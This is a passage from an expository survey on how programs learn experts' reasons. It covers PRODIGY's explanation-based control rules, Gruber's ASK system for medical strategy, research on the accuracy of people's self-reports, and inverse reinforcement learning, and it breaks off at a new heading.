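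Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli work through one such proof in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986), for the integral ∫7x² dx. One operator moves the constant outside the integral sign, giving 7∫x² dx. The power rule, which turns ∫xʳ dx into xʳ⁺¹/(r+1) for any r except −1, solves the rest. The program has to explain why moving the constant was useful. An operator is defined as useful for an expression if the expression is not yet solved and applying the operator leads to one that the program can solve. An expression counts as solved when it has no integral sign left.

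The first half of the proof is immediate, since ∫7x² dx contains an integral sign. For the second half, the program uses the fact that the two operators together remove the sign. It works backwards through them to find what form the original integral must have had, because a heuristic that required solving the problem first would save no effort. The resulting rule is to move the constant out whenever the integrand is a constant times a power of x other than −1. The exception comes from the power rule, although −1 didn't come up in the example. Moving the constant out would help with ∫7/x dx too, but the rule omits that case because the proof relied on the power rule.

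This definition of "useful" requires only that a solution lie somewhere beyond the step. Take ∫(x+1)² dx. A student can substitute u for x+1, apply the power rule and substitute back, in three steps. Or she can multiply out the square and integrate term by term, in at least five. Both first steps are useful by this definition. To make the program recommend only steps on the most efficient path, Mitchell and his co-authors suggest replacing the definition and keeping the theory of integrals unchanged. A program that counted steps would learn to substitute. But a student who wanted to add the answer to other polynomials might prefer to multiply out, since that gives x³/3 + x² + x directly.

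### The planner's search tree

PRODIGY was a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, by Minton and Carbonell, describes how it learned from successful steps and also by explaining failures and cases where one goal interfered with another. Steven Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (1988) covers PRODIGY/EBL, the planner's explanation-based learning component.

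A user gives PRODIGY a starting state, a goal, and a list of operators, each with preconditions and effects. The program builds a search tree in which each node holds a state and the goals still to achieve. In each round it makes four decisions: which node to expand, which of that node's goals to work on, which operator to use, and which objects to apply the operator to. If the operator's preconditions hold, the program applies it; otherwise, the missing preconditions become new goals.

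Control rules can guide any of these decisions. When no rule applies, PRODIGY makes a quick, arbitrary choice. *Designing an Integrated Architecture* (Carbonell, Gil and colleagues, 1990) calls this policy casual commitment. If PRODIGY then has to back up a long way because of that choice, it tries to learn the rule that would have prevented the mistake.

The finished tree contains wrong choices as well as right ones, so PRODIGY's proofs can explain what was wrong with a rejected option, whereas LEAP's dealt only with the circuit the designer entered. However, the choices in PRODIGY's tree are the program's own. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986) called PRODIGY a learning apprentice in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation-based learning*. A user could guide its search, but PRODIGY/EBL explains what happened in that search and has no record of why the user gave the guidance.

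### From a dead end to a rule

Minton tested the program on machine-shop scheduling, among other domains. In a simplified example with illustrative details, a part has to become cylindrical and polished. Two operators make parts cylindrical. ROLL leaves a part hot and removes any polish, while LATHE leaves it cold but rough. POLISH works only on a cold part, and no operator cools a hot one.

Suppose PRODIGY has no control rules and happens to work on the shape first and choose ROLL. The part is now cylindrical and hot. Only POLISH can achieve the other goal, and it needs a cold part, so the program is stuck. It backs up to the choice of operator, tries LATHE, and then polishes the part.

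To explain why ROLL failed, the program needs a theory of its own search as well as of the shop. In the theory of search, for example, an operator fails if the node it leads to fails, and a node fails if no operator can achieve one of its goals. Rolling makes the part hot, but POLISH needs a cold part, no other operator can polish it, and no operator can cool it. This proves that the node after ROLL fails, and therefore that ROLL fails.

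Minton's method for turning this into a rule, explanation-based specialization, starts from the general concept "this operator fails at this node". It replaces each term with the more specific conditions that the example met, until only conditions that the program can check directly are left. The result matches what other explanation-based methods get by generalizing the proof:

IF the current goal is to make x cylindrical, and x must also end up polished, THEN reject ROLL.

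The proof never used the part's size or material, so the rule doesn't mention them. It did use the fact that no operator cools a part, which is a fact about the whole list of operators. Unlike LEAP, PRODIGY can compare a choice with every alternative, because the user has listed them all. But if the shop buys a cooling bath, somebody has to withdraw the rule, even though rolling still has the same effects.

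PRODIGY/EBL explains failure and three other things about a choice, and each leads to a particular kind of rule.

| What the program explains | Kind of rule | Example from the machine shop |
|---|---|---|
| The choice failed | reject it | don't roll a part that has to be polished |
| Every other choice failed | select it | for such a part, consider only the lathe |
| The choice undid a goal already achieved | prefer an alternative | shape the part before polishing it |
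| The choice succeeded | prefer it | try the lathe first |

The third row arises when the program polishes first and then has to polish again because the lathe has roughened the surface. This leads only to a preference rule, since in some problems every order of work undoes something. At each decision PRODIGY applies the selection rules, then the rejection rules, and then uses the preference rules to order the remaining options. After a mistaken preference the program loses time but can still try the other options, whereas a mistaken rejection can keep it from finding the solution.

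The last row involves the weakest comparison. A proof that the lathe led to a solution need not include rolling. Even if rolling would have worked equally well, the program could learn to prefer the lathe because it had explained the lathe's success. This does no harm when the goal is to find any solution quickly.

### Correct rules that slow the program down

PRODIGY has to check its control rules each time it makes a decision, which takes time. A condition such as "some block is on another block that is on a third" may require trying many combinations of blocks. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) requires that the benefits of applying control knowledge outweigh the time spent testing whether it applies. The difficulty of meeting this requirement became known as the utility problem.

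A rule's utility is the search time it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, minus the time it takes to check. In a made-up example, a rule saves 200 milliseconds and applies at one decision in 50, so it saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision. If checking the rule takes 6 milliseconds per decision, the program is slower with the rule than without it, even if the proof behind the rule is correct.

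To deal with this, PRODIGY first compresses a new rule by simplifying its conditions, partly with facts about the subject. If compression cuts the checking time in the example from 6 milliseconds to 1, the rule saves a net 3 milliseconds per decision. PRODIGY then monitors the rule during later problem solving and discards it if the estimated time it saves is less than the time spent checking it. In *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's book, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that the program typically kept only about 20% of its rules.

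Estimating the savings is difficult because rules overlap. If two rules reject the same dead end, either alone would save the whole search below it, but the second then saves nothing and takes time to check. Zito-Wolf points out that ineffective rules can also lower the savings credited to good ones, so the program may misjudge rules. The problem also arose outside PRODIGY. *COMPOSER*, which presents a statistical method for deciding which learned knowledge to keep, cites a series of demonstrations in which learning made planners worse.

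### How much the rules helped

Minton ran the program on several hundred problems in three subjects: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and machine-shop scheduling. He generated the problems at random, with settings that controlled their difficulty. In each subject, the program first learned from selected training problems. Then, in a settling phase, it learned no new rules but measured the utility of those it had. Finally, it worked through test problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

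PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast with the learned rules as without them, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton also compared the learned control rules with macro-operators, which store a useful sequence of steps as one step, and the control rules did better in two of the three subjects. Both compression and the utility check were essential.

A factor of two or three is a smaller gain than control rules might give. If a program has 3 options at each of 10 decisions, there are 59,049 paths to search. Ruling out one option at each decision leaves 1,024 paths, about 58 times fewer. With 5 decisions, the reduction is only about 8 times. So the benefit ought to grow quickly with the size of the problem. Zito-Wolf found that Minton's overall results didn't clearly show this growth, although some individual examples in the book did.

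The program was also sensitive to the choice and order of its training problems, so Minton arranged them from easy to hard. It usually found better explanations in simple problems, while long or complicated ones led to rules too specific to be worth checking. An apprentice that watches experts at work would have to learn from whatever problems came up, and experts are likely to spend much of their time on complicated ones.

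Most of the useful rules came from failures and goal interactions rather than successes. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) attributes the program's results to whether its explanations are recursive, meaning that they repeat the same argument inside themselves. Proofs of success are often recursive. To prove that unstacking will clear a block with three others on top of it, a program may use the same argument three times, and the resulting rule covers only stacks of that height. The explanations of failure in Minton's domains were usually shorter and not recursive.

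Etzioni also built STATIC, a program that writes control rules by analysing the operators before any problem solving, without using examples. It matched PRODIGY/EBL's performance in all of Minton's subjects. Carbonell and colleagues report that it learned ten to a hundred times faster on some subjects, though not every subject allows learning without examples. So in Minton's tests, watching the search was a convenient way to find useful rules, but the operators and the planner already contained the information in them. Designers had at least picked the circuits behind LEAP's rules, whereas no expert's preferences went into STATIC's.

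### When the program's aim is also the expert's

*Planning and learning in PRODIGY* gives the system's learning a single goal, to improve the program's search for solutions. A proof that a choice is better therefore means that it helps PRODIGY find a solution or avoid wasted search. A machinist who knows that hot parts can't be polished may avoid rolling for the same reason. But if she avoids it because the lathe is next to her bench, the proof explains why her choice worked and gives the wrong account of why she made it. Carbonell and colleagues didn't claim that PRODIGY's proofs capture an expert's reasons. They designed the system to be useful, and wrote that any resemblance to human cognition was an accident, a limit of their imagination, or perhaps a sign that the mind had found the same solution.

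Suppose a planner like PRODIGY has an operator for each of the three circuits from the first section, and its goal is (a OR b) AND (c OR d). Whichever operator it tries first succeeds, so it has no failure to explain and no reason to back up. Any preference it learns from that success depends on the order in which it tried the circuits. Nothing in the search reflects the designer's preference for the three NOR gates.

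A builder could add it by defining the better circuit as the one with fewer cell types, which makes the proof easy. Every circuit uses at least one type and the three-NOR circuit uses exactly one, so no circuit can beat it, even one that nobody has drawn, although others may tie. If the builder defines "better" by transistor count instead, the program can prove that the OR-AND-invert circuit beats the other two. Both proofs are sound, but the first gives the designer's reason only if she wanted uniform cells, and the second only if she wanted fewer transistors. Neither gives her reason if she chose for low power or because the next engineer would find the circuit easier to read.

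Control rules can state preferences like these, and Carbonell and colleagues list better solutions, such as more reliable or cheaper ones, among the rules' purposes. But the four things PRODIGY/EBL explains don't include the quality of a finished plan, and *Using Multi-Strategy Learning to Improve* notes that research on learning for planners had focused much more on speed than on quality. Zito-Wolf argues more broadly that proof is too narrow a model of explanation, because it excludes whatever the theory doesn't already imply. That usually includes an expert's own aims.

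Even when people wrote PRODIGY's rules by hand, their reasons could be missing. One hand-written set of rules for the machine shop contains the rule against rolling a part that has to be polished, but its author disabled that rule and kept a simpler one that always rejects rolling. The author may have thought that the lathe could always do the job, wanted a rule that was quicker to check, or had some reason unrelated to the planner. With a complete theory of the shop, a program could work out whether the simpler rule ever makes it miss a solution, but not which of these reasons the author had.

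## ASK: asking the expert why this action and not that one

*Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge* (Gruber, 1989) describes ASK, a program that asked physicians to explain their choices. When the medical system they were using recommended a step they disagreed with, they could stop it, and ASK would ask them what it should have recommended instead, and why. Gruber developed ASK in his doctoral work at the University of Massachusetts. Its main subject was the medical work-up, in which a physician gathers information about a patient, assesses it and plans treatment.

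Gruber's colleagues had already found it hard to get a strategy out of an expert through ordinary interviews when they built MUM, a program that planned work-ups for patients with chest or abdominal pain. The physician they interviewed explained his choice of tests by mentioning broad goals, such as starting with whatever was cheap and quick, and guarding against dangerous diseases. A program cannot follow this advice until somebody specifies what each test costs, when to suspect a dangerous disease, and what to do if the cheap tests cannot detect it. It was much easier to get him to go through particular work-ups step by step, but those accounts left out his reasons, applied to one patient each, and could not be followed if any step was impossible.

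### Knowing what is true and knowing what to do next

Gruber distinguishes substantive knowledge, which is about what is true, from strategic knowledge, which an agent uses to decide what to do next when its actions affect the outside world. A lawyer uses substantive knowledge to identify the relevant features of past cases and strategic knowledge to decide which case to cite. A physician needs to know how strongly a test result supports a diagnosis and whether to order that test now. Strategic knowledge is a kind of control knowledge. Many of PRODIGY's control rules only saved computing time, whereas ordering a test costs money and may put the patient at risk.

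ASK's medical system took its substantive knowledge from MUM as a network connecting evidence to hypotheses such as angina (chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart). Its strategic knowledge consisted of three kinds of rules.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example for chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | proposes actions | if there are no active hypotheses yet, propose general questions |
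| Filter | removes proposed actions | remove anything the physician has already done |
| Selection | picks the most desirable of the rest | prefer cheap actions that might suggest a new hypothesis |

The system offers the user the actions that remain after it applies these rules. She picks one and enters the result, and the system updates its hypotheses and applies the rules again. If a specific selection rule and a more general one both fit, the specific one takes precedence, which Gruber calls shadowing. For example, the rule in the table shadows a rule that merely prefers cheap actions. Because of shadowing, the system doesn't need a numerical score to combine the rules' recommendations.

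Unlike PRODIGY, ASK had no theory from which it could prove such rules, so it had to get them from people.

### An EKG rather than an upper GI series

*Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Day and colleagues, 1990) reproduces the screens of a sample dialogue. The user has already worked through the inexpensive questions and the physical examination, and the system offers seven options. Five are tests, including an EKG, which records the heart's electrical activity, and an upper GI series, a set of X-rays of the upper digestive tract. The other two are trial treatments, in which the patient takes a drug and the response helps with the diagnosis. The system does not rank the seven, because its rules at this point require only that an action could provide evidence about an active hypothesis.

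The expert decides to teach the system to choose better. She first classifies the mistake by indicating that none of the options was wrong to suggest, but some are preferable to others. She then names the EKG as the action she would have chosen and the upper GI series as one she would not. The upper GI series serves as the foil for a contrastive explanation, and the expert chooses it herself.

ASK next identifies which kind of rule is missing. A focus rule proposed both tests, and no selection rule separated them, so the system needs a selection rule that fits the EKG but not the upper GI series.

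To get the conditions of that rule, ASK lists the justifications it already has. The current goal is to gather evidence, and both the EKG and the upper GI series could provide some. These facts don't separate the two tests, so the expert has to add one that does. She selects the EKG's low cost from a window showing facts about the case.

The expert also wants to say that an EKG is quick, but the system has no feature for time, so she creates one called "time required". She marks it as an attribute of an action, like cost, applies it to diagnostic tests, and gives it eight ordered values, from immediate to months. In a table of tests, she enters a few minutes for the EKG and a day for the upper GI series, then adds both to her justifications. ASK's user could thus add a feature in the middle of a case, whereas LEAP's builders had to state in advance, as determinations, which features matter.

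ASK turns the justifications into a rule and generalizes it. It replaces the EKG with a variable, so that the rule covers any action with the same features. It changes "low cost" to "low cost or less" because another selection rule already treats cost that way. It has no precedent for time, so it asks about variants of the case. Would she still choose the EKG if it were immediate? If it took an hour, a few hours, or a day? Her answers set the limit at a few hours, and the result is this rule:

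IF the goal is to gather evidence about the active hypotheses, and the action could provide it, costs little or nothing, and takes a few hours at most, THEN select the action.

Finally, ASK shows her the rule in English and its effect on the current case, where the system now recommends only the EKG. She accepts the rule.

LEAP used a proof to decide which features a rule should keep, while ASK leaves this to the expert, who can include features that no theory of medicine would rank by importance. But she gave a reason for preferring the EKG to only one of the six other options. The rule also excludes a trial of nitroglycerine, a drug that relieves angina. In a second dialogue, that trial has a low cost too, and nitroglycerine usually works within minutes. The rule probably excludes it only because she defined time for diagnostic tests, so a trial treatment has no time value for the rule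 to check. The system now makes the same choice as she does, but she has not told it why an EKG is better than nitroglycerine.

### When the expert ignores cost

In the second dialogue, the early data suggest that the patient may have a very serious condition that needs immediate diagnosis. The system follows its rule about cost and recommends options including the nitroglycerine trial. The user thinks it should have recommended a stress test, which records how the heart responds to exertion. The system did not recommend the test because its cost is medium.

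Her reason is that, with a critical condition in question, one should look for conclusive evidence and disregard cost. The system already has a list of critical hypotheses, which in this case are two forms of angina. It also has a feature for evidence that could settle a hypothesis, but until now it has applied that feature only to all active hypotheses together. She applies it to the critical ones, and the only action that qualifies is the stress test. She selects this fact as her justification, and ASK produces a second rule:

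IF the goal is to gather evidence about the active hypotheses, and the action could provide such evidence, and it could settle a critical hypothesis, THEN select the action regardless of cost.

Because of its clause about cost, this rule takes precedence over the older one when both apply. If no action could settle a critical hypothesis, the older rule still applies and the system goes back to low-cost tests.

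ASK therefore learns directly which measures the expert cares about, which a circuit designer's finished circuit could not show, and it learns something about their weights. Gruber describes a family of selection rules as a set of acceptable trade-offs. Each rule covers a region of possible costs, times and diagnostic values, and shadowing ranks some regions above others. But the ranking doesn't specify how much extra cost is acceptable for a given gain in time or diagnostic value. The user preferred a medium-cost test in one emergency, but the new rule would choose a test at any price. If a case came up in which the price was too high, she would have to add another rule.

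Gruber thinks rough comparisons of this kind are enough for most steps in a work-up, but he makes an exception for the last decision, whether to perform an angiogram. This X-ray study of the heart's arteries may lead to open-heart surgery. Other researchers had successfully analysed the angiogram decision with numerical probabilities and values.

### Experience with physicians and engineers

Gruber used ASK to rebuild MUM's strategy from scratch, replacing procedures that an engineer had written in Lisp. The physician who had been MUM's expert then used ASK to add medical detail to a general strategy, in dialogues like the two above, and taught a colleague to use it. So at least one expert could get his reasons into a working program without writing code. Gruber doesn't report how many rules he added, or how the system's work-ups compared with a physician's before and after they were added.

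The colleague's first attempt went wrong. He wanted the system to ask all its questions about the patient's history and examination before it proposed any tests, but when he explained this, ASK generated a filter rule. A selection rule would have put the questions ahead of the tests. The filter rule banned the tests altogether, and nobody noticed until the questions ran out and the system had nothing left to suggest. The physician's reason was clear enough, but he had to know the difference between the two kinds of rule to express it correctly. Gruber acknowledges that ASK can make such misunderstandings worse, because it gives the impression of accepting explanations, whereas an ordinary rule editor shows users that they are editing rules.

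ASK worked best when the features an expert needed already existed or resembled existing ones. "Time required" was easy to define because it works like cost. The feature that identified the stress test, evidence that could settle a hypothesis, was much harder to define, and programming it required understanding the system's internals. The same difficulty arises outside medicine. Gruber cites Ross Quinlan, the developer of ID3, who spent three months devising good features of chess positions so that his program could learn from them in seconds.

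The features were also the main difficulty when Gruber tried to reproduce the strategy of NEOMYCIN, another medical program. NEOMYCIN took up a general category of disease and then pursued its subtypes one by one. The chest-pain system had no hierarchy of diseases, so ASK could not learn this strategy until somebody reorganized the system's medical knowledge.

Some experts gave reasons that ASK could not use. When Gruber tried to model cancer treatment, specialists often justified a drug by saying it was part of the next combination in the patient's protocol, the fixed plan of a clinical trial. They did not say, for example, that the combination helps keep a tumour from becoming resistant, or compare it with other drugs they could have given. Gruber thought it unrealistic to expect more, because the protocols are experiments to find out which treatments work. "The protocol calls for it" may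 accurately explain why the physician gave the drug, but it would not help a program choose a drug for a patient outside the trial.

An expert may give a good reason for an action but omit the circumstances in which it holds. Physicians choose cheap tests that reveal a little early in a work-up, and more expensive tests that reveal a lot later. If an expert teaches ASK the rule for choosing cheap tests without mentioning that it is for the early phase, the rule will also apply later. ASK narrows its rule with each justification the expert gives, so the rule stays too broad if she leaves out a condition she takes for granted. Gruber partly fixed this by starting the system with general rules that already distinguished the main phases of a work-up.

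Gruber concluded in his dissertation, *The acquisition of strategic knowledge*, that a program can trade some expressive power for rules that are easier to get from experts. The three kinds of rule keep ASK's questions simple but limit which strategies an expert can teach it. For instance, they assume that one can choose actions one at a time. This suits a physician ordering tests, but not one choosing a set of antibiotics that must work together against several infections.

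### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

ASK depends on experts' ability to justify their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

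People can also credit the wrong influence when the right one is in plain view. In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. Most people missed this until Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room. They then typically found it within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint that Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

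Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give reasons for a choice usually don't consult a memory of making it, but judge what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to assess a job applicant from a long file. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect them.

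| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of the women's reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of the women's reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Likability | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The women accurately reported what affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but outsiders guessed just as accurately. On the other ratings, the women's reports were much closer to the outsiders' guesses than to the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guesses of people who have merely heard the situation described.

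By this standard, the EKG dialogue shows very little about the expert's self-knowledge, because any physician could have guessed that she liked a cheap, quick test. ASK's screen may encourage plausible answers by listing the EKG's low cost as an item to select. If she preferred the EKG out of habit, nothing on the screen would lead her to say so.

In later experiments on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues secretly swapped the photograph a person had chosen for the one they had rejected. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. So people can give a fluent, specific explanation for a choice they never made.

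Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is limited partly because they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions were no better than their subjects'. They acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that people may have been right to think something else mattered more. Someone could care about fabric and still have a weak preference for the stockings on the right, since the fabric was the same in every pair.

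Critics objected to the statistics of the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis of its data found evidence that people did have some access to their own reasoning. Each correlation in the table is based on averages for only five facts, and with so few points a correlation can easily be near zero by chance. Each woman also read only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure the effect of the spilled coffee on the group but not on any one woman. If a woman correctly said that the coffee had put her off, the study could not have confirmed it.

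Even if Nisbett and Wilson are broadly right, the reasons experts give may still usually be true. They expect people to be accurate when the real influence is conspicuous and plausible, and the cost of a medical test is both. But a program needs to ask an expert mainly about reasons that other people could not guess, and those are the ones she is most likely to get wrong. Gruber raises a related worry that practice makes knowledge tacit. After years of experience, physicians may connect a situation directly with an action and no longer be aware of the steps they once reasoned through.

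### Justifying an action without explaining it

Gruber answers Nisbett and Wilson that people may be unable to describe the mental process behind a choice and still be able to justify the choice, and that ASK requires only the justification. He compares the expert with a good teacher. Professors of medicine may not follow their own advice, but that doesn't make it wrong.

This defends ASK as a way to build a useful system, but it gives up the claim that ASK finds out why experts act as they do. In the terms of the first section, ASK collects what an expert regards as normative reasons, and her motivating reasons may be different. The question it asks her also suggests this, since it is about what the system should have recommended and not about anything she did with a patient. If she always orders an EKG first out of habit but teaches that one should start with whatever is cheap and quick,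 ASK learns what she teaches, which may be the better rule for a hospital.

ASK still reveals much more about an expert's choice than a proof of correctness does. Both tests in the dialogue were legitimate, and ASK recorded a consideration that one person thought favoured the first. An expert who cares about something unusual can also add it to ASK, as long as she knows she cares about it and can define a feature for it. The expert has to find the right words for her preference, a job researchers have since tried giving to language models.

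### Testing a stated reason on new cases

Another reply to Nisbett and Wilson is that one can check a stated reason without trusting the person who gave it. An expert's reason implies what she would choose in cases she hasn't seen yet. If she says she prefers the EKG because it is cheap and quick, she should choose another test when it is equally cheap and quick and would reveal more. If she orders an EKG anyway, she has left out part of her reason or is wrong about why she chooses it.

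The test should include a comparison with outsiders. Suppose an expert chooses between two diagnostic tests in each of 40 new cases. A rule based on her stated reasons predicts 34 of her choices, and a rule written by a colleague who has never watched her work predicts 33. Her reasons predict her choices well, but asking her for them has added almost nothing to what any physician knows. If the colleague's rule predicted only 22, that would be good evidence that she had told the program something about herself.

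ASK did part of this with its questions about an EKG that took an hour or a day, which tested how far her reason extended. But her answers were also reports, and people's forecasts about themselves can be as unreliable as their explanations. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. A written assurance that the shocks would do no permanent damage did not affect their predictions, but most of those who had read it said it had, and those who had not read it tended to say it would have. An expert who says she would still order an EKG that took three hours is making the same kind of prediction.

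ASK also showed the expert what her new rule would do, but only in the case she had just used to teach it. Later use tested the rule further, since she could stop the system whenever a recommendation seemed wrong. In both tests she judged the system's recommendation without first choosing an action herself, so she may have accepted a reasonable recommendation that she would not have made.

Gruber saw that a library of past cases would help ASK by letting it check each new rule against earlier decisions. But experts kept adding features that the old cases did not record. One can fill in a fixed attribute, such as how long a test takes, at any point. But whether a test could have settled a critical hypothesis depends on what the physician suspected at that moment, so ASK would have had to save the system's entire working memory with every case. He thought this might take a lot of resources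 and left it for later research. Even one completed work-up in such a library would probably have exposed the second physician's filter rule, because it would have included actions that the rule prohibited.

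## Reward inference: working back from choices to aims

An expert's choices are evidence about her aims even when nobody asks her to explain them. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates an agent's aims from its actions. LEAP started from what a circuit had to do and proved that the designer's gates did it. Reward inference works in the opposite direction. It assumes that the designer chose well and infers the aim her choice served, which it expresses numerically as a reward function.

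The method doesn't rely on the expert's explanations, so it avoids the errors that Nisbett and Wilson found in people's accounts of themselves. However, it requires an assumption about how people choose.

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem and gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, quotes their two motives. The first is that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to collect reward, might be a good model of how people and animals learn. The second is that an engineer who wants a program to behave well in a particular domain needs a reward to train it on. Ng and Russell also expected the reward to describe the behaviour much more briefly than a list of what the agent does in every situation.

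### When a reward makes a choice the best one

Ng and Russell model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of several states, each action leads to a next state with known probabilities, and the reward depends on the state the agent reaches. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now is worth 9 now.

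Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and P_a gives the same probabilities when it always takes action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + ..., which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state under its policy. Multiplying by P_π − P_a compares these totals for the states that the policy's action leads to and the states that a leads to. The condition therefore holds when the agent could not gain in any state by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy.

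In this form, the circuit designer starts with an empty module and has three actions, one for each circuit, each leading to a finished state that she never leaves. The condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C). If the reward is minus the number of transistors, A, B and C score −18, −12 and −10, and the condition fails because C beats B. If it is minus the number of cell types, they score −2, −1 and −2, and the condition holds. It also holds if the reward is minus the number of stages, where B and C tie at −2.

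A reward of zero everywhere also meets the condition, because the left side is then zero whatever the tables contain. Every policy is optimal for an indifferent designer in every environment, so B is optimal for her, and watching her for longer cannot rule this reward out. Amin and Singh add that a method that always recognizes indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents who do want something, because an indifferent agent can behave like any of them. They therefore count a method as successful if it identifies every reward except a constant one.

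Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. For the designer, if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, that reward gives 1 to B and 0 to A and C. This means only that she chose B because she wanted B, which doesn't help with her next module. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) excludes the zero reward in a similar way, by maximizing the gap between the expert's policy and a deliberately poor one, such as acting at random. The poor policy again serves as the foil of a contrastive explanation, so the inferred reward depends on which foil the researcher picks. The 2026 review cites the criticism that such margins treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than every alternative, although the designer may have thought B only slightly better than C.

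### Matching an expert without knowing her aims

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this difficulty by setting an easier goal. Their example is highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, a preference for the middle lane and many other factors. They could drive competently but didn't believe they could specify how much weight each factor should get. Copying an expert's exact movements wouldn't work, because the traffic is different every time.

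One approach assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. An agent's average total reward is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the total amounts of each feature it collects on average, with later amounts discounted. Suppose a circuit designer cares only about the number of transistors, stages and cell types. If an apprentice's circuits match hers on average in all three, she would rate the apprentice's work as highly as her own on average, whatever weight she gives each measure. The apprentice therefore doesn't have to know the weights.

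Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no allowed weights give the expert a margin above a small threshold ε. The program can then bring its average features within ε of the expert's by choosing one of the collected policies at random each time it starts a task.

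They prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that with probability at least 1 − δ the result is within ε of the expert's performance if the program has seen

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and each feature lies between 0 and 1. For one-step choices with three features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,900 circuits. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer would probably do.

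Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary on their method, compares the "reward" in each round to a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier can no longer tell them apart, and the algorithm can reach that point without identifying what the expert wanted.

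An apprentice can also match the designer's averages without making her choices. If the number of transistors were the only feature, an apprentice could use circuit A for a quarter of the modules and C for the rest, and average 12 transistors as she does, without ever drawing B. With all three measures as features, only B matches. Abbeel and Ng show that if she cares about something outside the list of features, the apprentice's loss is at most proportional to the part of her reward that the features miss. A person again has to choose the features, as with LEAP's determinations and ASK's dialogues.

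### One choice and three possible aims

An apprentice that has to work under new conditions needs to know more about the designer's aims, and probability theory gives a way to estimate them. Suppose she has one of three aims (fewest transistors, fewest stages or fewest cell types), and we think them equally likely before she chooses. For each aim, we work out how likely she would be to choose B if she had that aim. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply these probabilities by the starting ones and rescale the results to add up to 1.

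If she considered only A and B, she would have chosen B under any of the three aims, since B is better on every measure, so each aim keeps its probability of 1/3. If she also considered C, she would have chosen C if she wanted the fewest transistors. If she wanted the fewest stages, B and C would have been equally good, and we can assume she would have picked each with probability 1/2. She would have been certain to choose B only if she wanted the fewest cell types.

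| Aim | Chance of B from A and B | Resulting probability | Chance of B from A, B and C | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest transistors | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest stages | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fewest cell types | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The same finished circuit therefore either leaves the program's probabilities for her aims unchanged or rules out one aim completely, depending on which alternatives the program assumes she considered. The assumption about ties also matters, because the last column becomes 0, 1/2 and 1/2 if she always breaks ties in favour of familiar gates.

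A program that doesn't know her choice set can give each possible set a probability. If the probability that C was among her options is 1/2, the three aims have probabilities of 2/9, 1/3 and 4/9. The calculation also lowers the probability that she considered C from 1/2 to 1/3, because she would have been less likely to choose B if she had. This is a sensible compromise, but the program needs a basis for the initial 1/2. VEXED's record showed that A was on her screen, but for a circuit that was not on the list, the program would need to know something about her habits.

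### Allowing for mistakes

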